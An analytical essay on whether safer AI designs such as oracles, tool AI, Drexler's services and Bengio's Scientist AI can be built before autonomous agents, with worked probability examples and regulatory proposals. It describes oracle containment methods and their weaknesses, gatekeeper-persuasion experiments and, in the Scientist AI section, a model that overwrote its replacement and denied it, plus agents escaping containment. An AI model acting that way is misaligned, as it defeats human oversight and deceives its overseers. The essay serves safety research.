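# Whether safety-oriented design choices can steer which transformative AI systems are built first

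## What it would mean to steer the first transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who study its dangers disagree about what form the first systems will take. Some hope that developers will begin with limited systems, such as ones that only answer questions, because researchers can offer a safer design and developers can choose it. Others expect competition between companies and states to lead developers to build systems that act on their own first. Which view is right affects whether someone who invents a safer kind of AI should expect anyone to build it in time, and whether publishing the invention would do more good than harm.

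### "Transformative" and "first"

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for a philanthropic funder that was about to make AI risk a priority. The rough definition is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition lists three ways to qualify:

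- AI systems could fill every function of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

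Karnofsky adds that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Neither definition requires a machine with the full range of human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might be enough, if it sped up research on the scale of the Scientific Revolution. If only an artificial worker that needs no people could count as transformative, then autonomous systems would come first by definition. The detailed definition leans that way, since a system that only answers questions can't run experiments and so can't fill every function of a scientist. The rough definition is the better one to use because it leaves open which design comes first.

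"First" is the harder word to define, as three imaginary companies show. In 2031 Alder trains a system that could replace all its scientists, and keeps it in-house for testing. A year later Birch sells a weaker assistant that half the world's hospitals and ministries adopt. In 2034 Cedar finishes a system that designs its own successors so quickly that no rival ever catches up. Alder was first to have the capability, Birch was first to reach wide use, and Cedar was first to gain a permanent lead. If Alder's system only answered questions while Cedar's acted on its own, a campaigner for question-answering systems could have claimed success in 2031 but would have failed to steer Cedar's system, which mattered more.

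Which of these companies deserves the most attention depends on how AI progresses. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers a future in which early versions of superintelligence, meaning general AI far beyond human cognitive abilities, quickly build more advanced versions. In that future, Cedar is the company to worry about because it might hold what the paper calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead so large that its holder could impose order on the world alone, for example by taking central control of a dangerous technology. If progress is gradual and many developers keep pace, Birch probably has more influence, because people form habits, write laws and build products around the system they use.

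Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, points out that developments in AI may largely determine its eventual impact long before most of that impact arrives. It compares this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been close to guaranteed by 1810, although most of them were still to come. If AI is like that, the chance to steer it could pass while daily life still looks much the same.

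### Oracles, tools, agents and containment

Most of the argument concerns a few types of system, and a single task shows how they differ. Suppose a company wants to plan a clinical trial for its new blood-pressure drug.

*Thinking inside the box*, a paper on how people might use and control oracles, defines an oracle as an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action in the world. For example, a researcher planning a clinical trial might ask an oracle how many patients the trial needs and whether to leave out people with kidney disease. The oracle would answer both questions, and the researcher would do everything after that.

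Tool AI computes and displays options while people decide and act. For the same drug, a tool might list forty possible trials, with each one's cost, length and chance of detecting a real effect. The team changes some assumptions, picks a design and writes to the hospitals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Karnofsky faulted it for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. His example, in a passage reposted for discussion in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person does but has no "utility", meaning a score for states of the world that it tries to raise. According to *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, Google Maps is a tool because it shows the user the route and doesn't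 drive the car.

An agent pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. Suppose the manager now tells an agent to "get this trial running by March". The agent drafts the protocol, writes to thirty hospitals, negotiates fees, replaces two hospitals that recruit too slowly and files the ethics application. A person approves the budget at the start and reads a summary every Friday.

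Containment means restricting an AI system's channels to the outside world, whatever its internal design. The company could run the same agent on a computer with no network connection and let it send text to one employee. The agent would still be working towards a trial by March, but it could act only through what it wrote to that employee, so from the outside it would look like an oracle.

That resemblance causes a lot of confusion because it hides the difference between two kinds of limit. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making human-level AI safe, classifies confinement as an external constraint on behaviour and oracle AI as safety by internal design. External constraints depend on network cables, permissions and who reads the output. Internal design includes which results developers reward during training.

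The drug trial shows that "it can only send text" and "nobody trained it to bring anything about" are separate safety claims, and either can be true when the other is false. Suppose developers train a text-only system by rewarding it whenever its advice leads to a drug's approval. Training will then favour advice such as comparing the drug with a weak rival or leaving out patients who are likely to have side effects. The system can influence the trial this way without a network connection, as long as someone follows its advice. Suppose other developers reward a system purely for accurate forecasts and connect it to live hospital records. This system can reach much more of the world, but its training pushes it less towards any particular outcome. Containment fails when a channel leaks or the employee believes a misleading message, while a limit on training fails when the system learns something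 other than what its developers meant to teach.

Sotala and Yampolskiy count confinement and oracle AI among the more promising medium-term responses. For the long term, they look to human-like architectures and systems that learn human values. On that assessment, an oracle is a stopgap until a better solution is available, so it matters a great deal when it is built relative to other transformative systems.

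### Changing the order of technologies that nobody can stop

The standard argument for trying to change the order, rather than ban the dangerous design, comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen (2024) reproduces its key passage with a commentary in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom starts from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation might be fatal if the ban is on a self-replicating machine that could consume the biosphere.

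People can affect how fast technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive. Bostrom's policy of differential technological development is to hold back dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. One of his examples is to promote vaccines, antibacterial drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Another is to put defences against hostile nanotechnology in place before many independent powers can use it to attack.

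Bostrom included superintelligence in his list of technologies worth having early because he thought it would help with the other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today, and doubts that anyone can reliably tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance.

Applying the idea to AI designs raises a further difficulty. A vaccine and a biological weapon draw on overlapping science, but they are different products, so a funder can pay for just one of them. An oracle and an agent may share an underlying model and differ mainly in the ordinary software around it. Money spent on speeding up the oracle could therefore speed up the agent by nearly as much. Whether it would is an empirical question, and anyone applying the 2002 argument to AI can't assume that it wouldn't.

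### What has to be true

The claim that researchers can steer the first transformative AI by offering a safer design combines several claims, all of which have to be true.

First, the order in which systems are built must respond to deliberate effort. Work on oracles, for example, must lead to an oracle being built first when an agent otherwise would have been. The work doesn't change the order if every developer builds whatever sells best, or if oracles were going to come first anyway. The second possibility is easy to overlook when crediting the work.

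The favoured design must also actually be safer. A system that takes no actions can still give harmful advice to people who act on it. Even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges", according to the abstract of *Thinking inside the box*.

The early position must also have lasting effects. If an oracle leads by six months, that could matter a lot if people use the time to make agents safe, or if laws and products settle around the oracle so firmly that switching becomes impractical. If neither happens and everyone then abandons the oracle for agents, the lead matters little.

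The harm from spreading the design must be subtracted from any gain that remains under these conditions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people can misuse even a safe and successfully boxed oracle. For example, a system that answers questions about a blood-pressure drug may answer questions about poisons equally well.

In symbols, the expected value of the effort is

$$V = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, B - H$$

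where $p_1$ is the probability that the effort changes the order, $p_2$ the probability that the design is safer given that it does, $p_3$ the probability of lasting effects given both, $B$ the benefit if everything works, and $H$ the expected harm from spreading the design.

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured these quantities. Let $p_1$ be 0.5, $p_2$ be 0.6 and $p_3$ be 0.4. None of these is especially low, but their product is 0.12, or about one chance in eight. If success is worth 100 units, the effort is worth 12 before subtracting harm. Suppose publishing the design has a 30% chance of enabling misuse that does 20 units of harm. Then $H$ is 6, which cancels half of the gain. If $p_3$ falls to 0.2, the effort breaks even, and if it falls to 0.1, the effort does net harm, even though the design is just as good as before. The three probabilities don't reduce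 $H$, because a misuser can exploit a published design whether or not it came first.

The three probabilities probably depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate them separately and multiply them. Developers have most reason to race in the worlds where coming first matters most. Bostrom and colleagues expect a race to reduce investment in safety research, willingness to accept delays, and the use of control methods that need a lot of computing power. Suppose (again inventing the figures) that early position has lasting effects in 40% of possible futures, and that effort can change the order in 50% of futures overall but in only 30% of those where early position lasts. Both conditions then hold in 12% of futures, rather than the 20% obtained by multiplying the overall figures. With the same 0.6 for safety, the chance of success drops from 12% to 7.2%, and after subtracting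 the same harm, only 1.2 units remain.

Meeting one condition could also make another more likely. A law that forced developers to build oracles first might keep agents out for years, which would make the change in order last. Outcomes also come in degrees, and an effort that delays agents by a few months has not completely failed. The arithmetic can't establish whether steering works, but it does show that even good evidence for one condition isn't enough.

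### Three views

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly build agents in 2026. Their main products write and run code, operate other software and work through long tasks while a person checks in occasionally.

One response is that researchers should still try to get non-agentic systems built first, in the tradition of Karnofsky's tools and of oracle AI. This would require all of the conditions above to hold, and current practice makes the first look doubtful. A second view, summed up by the title of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that agents will come first regardless, because they are more useful and competition rewards usefulness. On this view, $p_1$ is close to zero and the quality of the safer design hardly matters.

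The third view mostly concerns the order in which AI is put to different uses, rather than the choice between oracle and agent. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) suggests that the way AI first becomes a big deal "might be pretty malleable". AI could change how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before anyone builds an extremely capable agent. Funders and technologists could speed up those uses, so that when such agents arrive, the people dealing with them understand their own situation better and are better able to act together.

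## The case for building oracles and tools first

The case for tools began as Karnofsky's objection to a plan by the Singularity Institute. In 2012 the Institute wanted to work out a "Friendly" goal for a superhuman AI, meaning one in harmony with what people want, before anyone built such a system. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the system on, even if it had succeeded in its work and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its safety argument. He thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this plan left no room for an experiment. A tool that only displayed its conclusions would allow experiments.

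### Leaving out the last step

Karnofsky compares two short programs. Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} P(A, D)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $P(A, D)$ is the program's predicted score for action $A$, and $A^*$ is the action with the highest score. The agent then carries out $A^*$, while the tool explains the calculation to a person by describing $A^*$, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well.

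He thought programmers could design nearly all software either to act on its results or to display them. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. He expected the same of general AI. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any of them.

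Neither of the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but people can look for ordinary errors like that. A powerful tool could also help with the safety problem. Before building an agent to pursue some goal, researchers could ask the tool what a system with that goal would do, read the prediction and revise the goal.

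Some people had told him that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that developers could improve a tool over a fixed number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to act to gather data. He defined a tool as treating its data as fixed and, if more would help, displaying what to collect and why. The hardest objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone that reckless wouldn't slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That works as a reply to the Institute, but it doesn't explain how a better tool would stop the race.

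Half of the argument still holds. A large language model, the kind of system behind most AI products in 2026, produces text, and the text does nothing until ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, passes it to other programs. Developers can therefore easily leave out the step that acts on the model's answer. But nobody wrote the step that produces the answer as a list of options with scores. Training adjusted billions of numbers inside the model, and people can't read a plan off those numbers the way they can compare routes on Google Maps. If training rewarded pleasing answers, the model may have learned to give those instead of accurate ones, and reading the code wouldn't reveal this. A developer who leaves out the execution step still has to show separately that the displayed answer is honest.

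### Guarding an oracle that may be hostile

Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles imagined a hostile agent in a box, whereas the tool he proposed had no motives to contain. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, written for the Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky still treated the tool as a kind of oracle. If a tool can acquire motives in training, research on confining oracles applies to it too.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom set out that work in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the methods more briefly and identifies the main danger as an oracle's ability to talk to people even from a sealed room. In experiments, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. He succeeded in three of five attempts, although each gatekeeper stood to gain ten dollars by refusing. A superintelligent oracle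 would presumably do better. It could also offer a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

The companion paper proposes several layers of defence and admits that they have gaps:

| Method | What it should prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical confinement, with no moving parts under the oracle's control | Escape by building or operating machinery | The oracle can still persuade its gatekeeper |
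| A short list of permitted answers, such as yes, no and undetermined | Long persuasive messages | The answers themselves can steer people |
| A reset after each run | Plans that span many conversations | It stops only certain long-term plans |
| Virtual machines inside other virtual machines | Reliable knowledge of which level is real | It helps mainly with technical systems that answer technical questions |
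| Limits on the questions and data people supply | Knowledge the oracle could exploit | Any question may give away more than people realise |
| Forbidden resources left as bait | Hidden disobedience | A superintelligent system would recognise the trap |
| Several isolated oracles answering the same question | Coordinated lies | Similar oracles may arrive at the same lie |

The paper recommends crude physical security precautions over clever ones, because an oracle without limbs can't break down a wall but might hack an advanced lock with a blinking light.

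Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers could slow any attempt to persuade people. A choice among three answers carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information. If English carries roughly one bit per character, the oracle would need more than 600 answers to spell out a persuasive letter of 1,000 characters. If people let it state probabilities to three figures, each answer could carry about ten bits, and about 100 answers would be enough. However, a hostile oracle could still kill many people with a single false "yes" to "is this vaccine safe?"

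The paper suggests catching false answers by checking a random sample after the oracle has given them, so that it can't predict which ones will be checked. People would also ask only questions that they could eventually answer themselves. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the checkers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the oracle's answers are false. That is good evidence of general reliability but weak protection against one well-placed lie. If a million answers include a single deadly falsehood, a sample of a thousand has a one in a thousand chance of containing it. Restricting the questions also removes much of the reason to build a superintelligent oracle, which is to answer questions people can't.

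According to the paper, the oracle's motives offer the most room for progress. Rewarding good behaviour is the easiest way to teach a system to be safe, but then it is hard to check what the system has learned. An explicit goal is easier to check but much harder to write. Even a rule to stay in the box must define the oracle to include exact copies, slightly altered copies, and groups of programs that together behave as it would.

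Despite these gaps, the paper still prefers oracles to autonomous AI, mainly because rival groups could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a safe autonomous AI to have their own values, but all of them could accept an oracle that stays confined and answers accurately. Specifying such an oracle takes far less information than specifying a full set of values, so the paper estimates that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to build, though the estimate isn't meant to be taken too literally. The agreement seems more secure for a question like whether a bridge will hold a train than for one like what caused a war, where two accurate answers can select different facts.

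### General ability without a general agent

The oracle papers describe a single, extremely capable system kept under guard. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposes a large collection of services, each of which uses limited resources and time to do a bounded task for a client. For example, a superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, they penalise any computation that doesn't improve the translation. On this view, a system can know a great deal about the world without planning how to change it.

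A translator can't do everything that a general AI could, so the proposal depends on services that develop other services. Suppose a hospital wants software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. One service interprets the request and asks what to do about patients with incomplete records. Others suggest designs, build candidates and test them on old cases. The hospital picks one, and further services monitor it, assess feedback from doctors and prepare an upgrade. None of the development services has to rewrite itself, because the product is a separate program that can stay fixed until the next version. If the services together can do this for any task, they have what Drexler counts as general intelligence, an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, even though no single service has that ability.

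AI services can also search for better training algorithms and network designs, and the results improve the services. Progress could become very fast without any one machine improving itself. Drexler argues that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build and would add little to what services already provide, so high-level services would come first. If he is right, developers don't have to give up anything to get the safer systems first. By the time someone built a dangerous agent, others could already have superintelligent security services to constrain it.

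He still allows for agents, since people will want systems that plan and act, and the services can develop stable agents for particular tasks. He also expects familiar harms such as misuse, accidents and economic disruption to come sooner than most people think.

As of 2026, developers have found plenty of demand for agents that carry out long tasks from start to finish, and a single model can translate, write code and plan. This makes it harder to expect that general ability will stay divided among narrow components simply because that is good engineering. It doesn't fully refute Drexler, because these agents aren't the self-transforming kind he thought pointless.

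### A rule that outsiders could check

If developers don't choose the safer design on its merits, its supporters need some way to hold them to it. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (Steve Byrnes, 2019) argues that oracles make it easier to reach an agreement on the safer design. Byrnes assumed that researchers could build capable oracles that answer honestly, and he responded to the writer Gwern's objection that agents are more useful, so somebody will build them.

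Byrnes answered that whatever people build, everyone will at some point have to agree to stop, because however good a safe design becomes, someone will be tempted by a more powerful and less safe one. Oracles are a reasonable place to stop because they could already speed up new technology and help people make better decisions. If an oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a stronger one, or how to build a safe agent.

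He gave two reasons why a rule allowing only oracles would be easier to enforce. First, if a company owns an agent that asks permission before acting, a rogue employee might only have to delete the code that makes it ask. Turning an oracle into an agent should be harder, though he wasn't sure by how much. Second, outside auditors might be able to check a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities.) If the rule were instead that agents must have a low impact, people would argue about how low is low enough. He would have exempted narrow robots, and admitted that he didn't know exactly where to draw that line.

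A commenter on the post objected that people may remain in the loop only technically, and that companies gain by removing them where reaction time matters, as in high-frequency trading. The rule about pixels has a related loophole, because a screen can display code. If an employee pastes that code into another machine every few minutes without reading it, the company is running an agent without breaking the rule.

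Byrnes labelled the post "low confidence" when he published it. In 2022 he added a note that it has some errors and is "certainly not reflective of my current thinking", but he didn't say which parts he had abandoned. The rogue-employee argument looks weak now that adding a scaffold may be enough to turn an oracle into an agent. The inspection argument holds up better because it works even if that conversion is easy, as long as auditors can detect it.

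*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) proposed a legal version of the line. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, performs at expert level but is also narrow. He classes GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as general but not strong in autonomy or intelligence.

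Under his proposal, the rules tighten as a system gains more of these properties:

- A system strong in one property might need a safety case before release, meaning a documented argument that its risk is low enough.
- If it is strong in two, the developer must register it before training and pass independent audits before release.
- If it is strong in all three, the government must approve the developer's plan before training starts. Release would require a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

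Liability law would push in the same direction. Everyone responsible for a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it did, even without proof of fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a safe harbour and face only ordinary, fault-based liability. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to combine all three properties until they could do so safely.

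Limits on computing would back this up. No developer could use more than $10^{27}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train a model, or run a system faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, the second limit is about the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training a small model on a large model's output wouldn't evade the first limit, because the large model's computing would count towards the total. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the hardware.

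The only outright ban is therefore on computing above the limits, and even that could change by international agreement. Below them, the full combination is illegal until a developer can offer guarantees that nobody yet knows how to give. The limits would also need constant revision. Aguirre reports that the computing needed for the same image recognition performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, after three years a developer could match a $10^{27}$ FLOP system with about $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well under the limit.

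*Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, would leave most of today's kinds of AI legal. It would allow narrow superhuman systems, general systems at human level, and "smart and general passive 'oracles'". Developers could also combine components that people can monitor, much as in the services model. People would make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would come with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The chapter concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, but expects the overall loss to be surprisingly small.

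The proposal permits oracles, but its own definitions may exclude powerful ones. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His definition of strong autonomy covers any system that people can easily make autonomous, so a powerful oracle that needs only a scaffold to become an agent would already have all three properties and would not be permitted. He suggests weakening such a system's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make it less useful for the work its supporters want it to do, such as planning a clinical trial.

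### Whether advice is safer than action

All these proposals assume that a system that advises is less dangerous than one that acts. That seems right for a given model, since taking away its means of acting removes some ways of doing harm and adds few new ones. How much safer the model becomes depends on what people do with its advice.

A system may learn to manipulate them, like the text-only system that developers rewarded for getting a drug approved. This can happen even when the developer only wants to help. Suppose a system advises patients about an operation that would bring each of them 10 units of benefit, side effects included. If it describes the operation accurately, 20% of patients agree to it, and if it hides the side effects, 90% do. A developer who rewards the system for patients' health gives it an average of 2 for the accurate description and 9 for the misleading one, so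 training favours deception. In general, the average reward for a message $m$ is

$$R(m) = \sum_a \Pr(a \mid m)\, U(a)$$

where $\Pr(a \mid m)$ is the chance that the person takes action $a$ after reading the message and $U(a)$ is the benefit of that action. Lying is one way to raise the chance of a beneficial action.

Drexler replies that developers can optimise advice without optimising people's acceptance of it. They can score the system on how well it estimates $U(a)$ for each action and leave $\Pr(a \mid m)$ out of the score. The system then gains nothing by hiding the side effects, and hiding them makes its estimate worse.

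This removes the direct incentive to mislead, but an accurate answer can still be incomplete. A system can describe five treatments correctly and leave out a sixth. The user can ask for more options, as a driver can with Karnofsky's route planner, but only if something prompts them to ask. Companies may also choose the wrong score. Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages", and Keep The Future Human calls personalised persuasion a significant threat from the tools it would permit. Its suggested remedies include laws on privacy and manipulation, and a requirement that assistants put their users' interests first. These remedies involve regulating companies, so safe design alone won't provide them.

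An oracle can change what it predicts even if it is not designed to persuade anyone. Suppose a trusted oracle publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 98%. If $f(q)$ is the chance of failure after the oracle announces $q$, a forecast is accurate whenever $f(q) = q$, so both of these forecasts are accurate. If developers train the oracle to minimise its squared error, the expected error of an accurate forecast is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0196 for the 98% forecast. Training on published forecasts would therefore favour the forecast that causes the bank run, because the outcome is more certain after it.

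Defenders can answer that developers should train the system only on forecasts that nobody acted on, such as ones about past events. Both Karnofsky's fixed data and Drexler's separation of learning from use allow for this, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a predictor that gets no reward for the effects of its answers. The oracle then has no incentive to cause a panic, but its forecasts can still affect events. It might correctly estimate an 80% chance that an epidemic will overwhelm the hospitals if nobody reads the forecast. If people then read it and stay at home, the chance might fall to 30%. A health ministry can avoid this problem by asking for separate estimates with and without school closures, since it decides whether to close the schools. Separate estimates for each response help much less with a bank run, because no single depositor decides whether one happens.

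Users may also stop checking a tool's recommendations after it has been right for months. If a proper review takes three minutes, one person can do 160 in an eight-hour day. A company whose tool makes 2,000 recommendations a day must hire a dozen more reviewers, slow down, or let people approve what they haven't read. Karnofsky would let people drop a review step only after experience showed it wasn't needed. That is sensible for routine errors, but a long record of good advice is weak evidence that a tool won't make a rare and disastrous mistake.

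Drexler expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, because the stakes are high, speed matters less and they have time to evaluate an AI's advice. He accepts that the advantage of speed can lead people to hand tactical decisions to AI in markets and on battlefields. His argument is plausible for a government that spends a month deciding whether to sign a treaty, but less reassuring for a company whose strategy is the sum of thousands of small decisions about prices, hiring and code. The company's managers may never face one large decision they could refuse to delegate.

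## Scientist AI, a design for a predictor without goals

In 2025 Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio proposed a way to train an AI system to give answers people could trust to be honest, and founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. The design, Scientist AI, centres on a non-agentic predictor, a system that learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true and gets no reward for the effects of its answers. The 2012 oracle papers examined ways to confine a superintelligence that might already be hostile, whereas Bengio wants to train one that is unlikely to acquire goals.

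### How training can create goals nobody chose

In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared current training to teaching an actor to imitate and please people. Developers first train a language model to continue human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and give some of the rewards for answers that human raters like.

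In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes several ways training could go wrong. The people who wrote the training text had goals such as staying alive, and a model that imitates their writing may also imitate behaviour that serves those goals. Raters sometimes prefer flattery to the truth and can't object to what they don't notice, so rewarding their approval can teach a model to flatter or conceal. Rewarding models for completing tasks could also teach them to avoid being shut down, because staying in operation helps with almost any task. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect from the system's answers.

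In the talk, Bengio described a test in which a model read in its files that a new version would replace it. The model copied itself over the new version, and when a person asked what had happened, it claimed not to know. He thinks similar mechanisms may explain 2026 incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated cyberattacks.

These cases show that models can behave as if they had such goals, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible, and Bengio calls his explanations hypotheses. The stage matters because his design addresses each one separately, labelling the training data to prevent imitation and restricting what developers may reward. If rewards for completing tasks cause most of this behaviour, the labelling adds little safety.

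### One query from source to answer

Suppose a doctor asks how likely it is that a new blood-pressure drug causes kidney failure in more than 1% of patients with kidney disease. The available sources include laboratory measurements from a trial and a press release in which the manufacturer claims the drug is harmless to kidneys.

The first stage, contextualisation, labels the sources before any training starts. Direct measurements, results of computer programs and mathematical proofs go into the dataset as facts, and nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what. The press release goes in as "the manufacturer claimed in March that the drug is harmless to kidneys", which is true whether or not the drug is harmless. The words "ignore all previous instructions" become a record that somebody wrote them, so they should influence the system less than they would a model that learned to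 follow instructions.

An example with invented numbers shows why the label matters. Suppose the chance that the drug is harmless is 50% before we read the press release, and the manufacturer would publish the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The release then raises the chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If an independent laboratory would make the same claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% when it is false, its report would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. A system that stored both claims as facts would lose this difference.

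The second stage is the predictor, $Q(y \mid x)$, which estimates the probability of a statement $y$ in a context $x$. Developers train it to approximate

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the prior, a broad set of starting probabilities that might favour simpler accounts of how the world works, and $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ labelled records. $P_n$ is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach from that prior and that data. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the data determine it. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. They would train the predictor from scratch, since an existing language model has already learned from unlabelled text. Suppose it gives the doctor's statement a probability of 10%.

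A quick estimate like this may be unreliable, so a third component, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements that could help. Here it might propose "the drug reduces blood flow through the kidneys". The predictor gives that statement a 40% chance of being true. It puts the chance of the doctor's statement at 30% if blood flow falls and 2% if it doesn't. The combined answer is

$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.132$$

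or about 13%. In practice the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results, and the doctor could read them to see what the answer depends on. The explainer also works during training. When the predictor has to account for the press release, the explainer must include "the drug is harmless to kidneys" among the possible reasons for it. That makes the predictor practise judging whether claims are true, even on subjects where the dataset has few direct measurements.

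Finally, a scaffold determines whether to release the 13%. The designers have specified a harmful event $H$, such as someone using the system's answers to kill ten people. In a check called the guardrail, the scaffold gets the predictor's probability of $H$ with and without the answer being released, then calculates how much releasing it raises the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the rise reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold returns "noprediction". Telling a doctor about kidney failure barely changes the chance of a mass killing, so the doctor gets the answer.

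LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example with a different outcome. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1% (an invented figure), the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, and any reasonable threshold would block the answer. Because the guardrail measures risk in log-odds, it is especially strict about rare disasters. Raising a risk from one in a million to ten in a million counts about five times as much as raising it from 30% to 40%.

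The guardrail treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. That is plausible when someone asks about toxins but not when a doctor asks about a patient in intensive care, and the paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

The scaffold also handles forecasts that affect what they predict. In the bank run example, a calming forecast and one that causes a panic would both prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Auditors can inspect the rule, but somebody still has to decide what it should be.

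### Consequence invariance

Training must not teach the predictor to favour the forecast that causes the panic. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. This applies to effects that developers observe, predict or merely want.

This excludes much of the reinforcement learning that companies use to build assistants and agents:

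| Practice | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that raters approve of | No | The reward depends on the answer's effect on the rater |
| Rewarding a system for completing tasks in the world | No | The reward depends on what the system brings about |
| Keeping whichever saved version did best after release | No | Selection depends on what happened after release |
| Penalising answers that would probably cause harm | No | Even a preference for good outcomes is a preference about outcomes |
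| Training the predictor to forecast the effects of an answer | Yes | It scores better for accuracy, not for causing a particular effect |
| Adding later events to the dataset for a new training run | Yes | They enter as ordinary records of what happened |

The definition seems to allow rewards for matching known answers from a fixed dataset, such as mathematical results, because those rewards don't depend on what an answer causes.

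Companies could find the rule in the third row hard to follow. Suppose a company trains five predictors, sells them all for a year and keeps the one whose customers renew most often. Customers may renew because the answers are accurate or because they are flattering. The company has then selected a predictor for its effects on people, even though no single training run broke the rule.

The paper also gives a mathematical version of the requirement. Take a fair coin that somebody will toss next year, and let $\sigma$ be a relabelling that swaps heads and tails while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For a predictor $Q$, let $\sigma Q$ be its mirror image, which treats heads as $Q$ treats tails. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

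$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

where $\Pr(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that a training step turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$. If training rewarded predictors for making heads more likely, it would favour some predictors over their mirror images, and the equation would fail.

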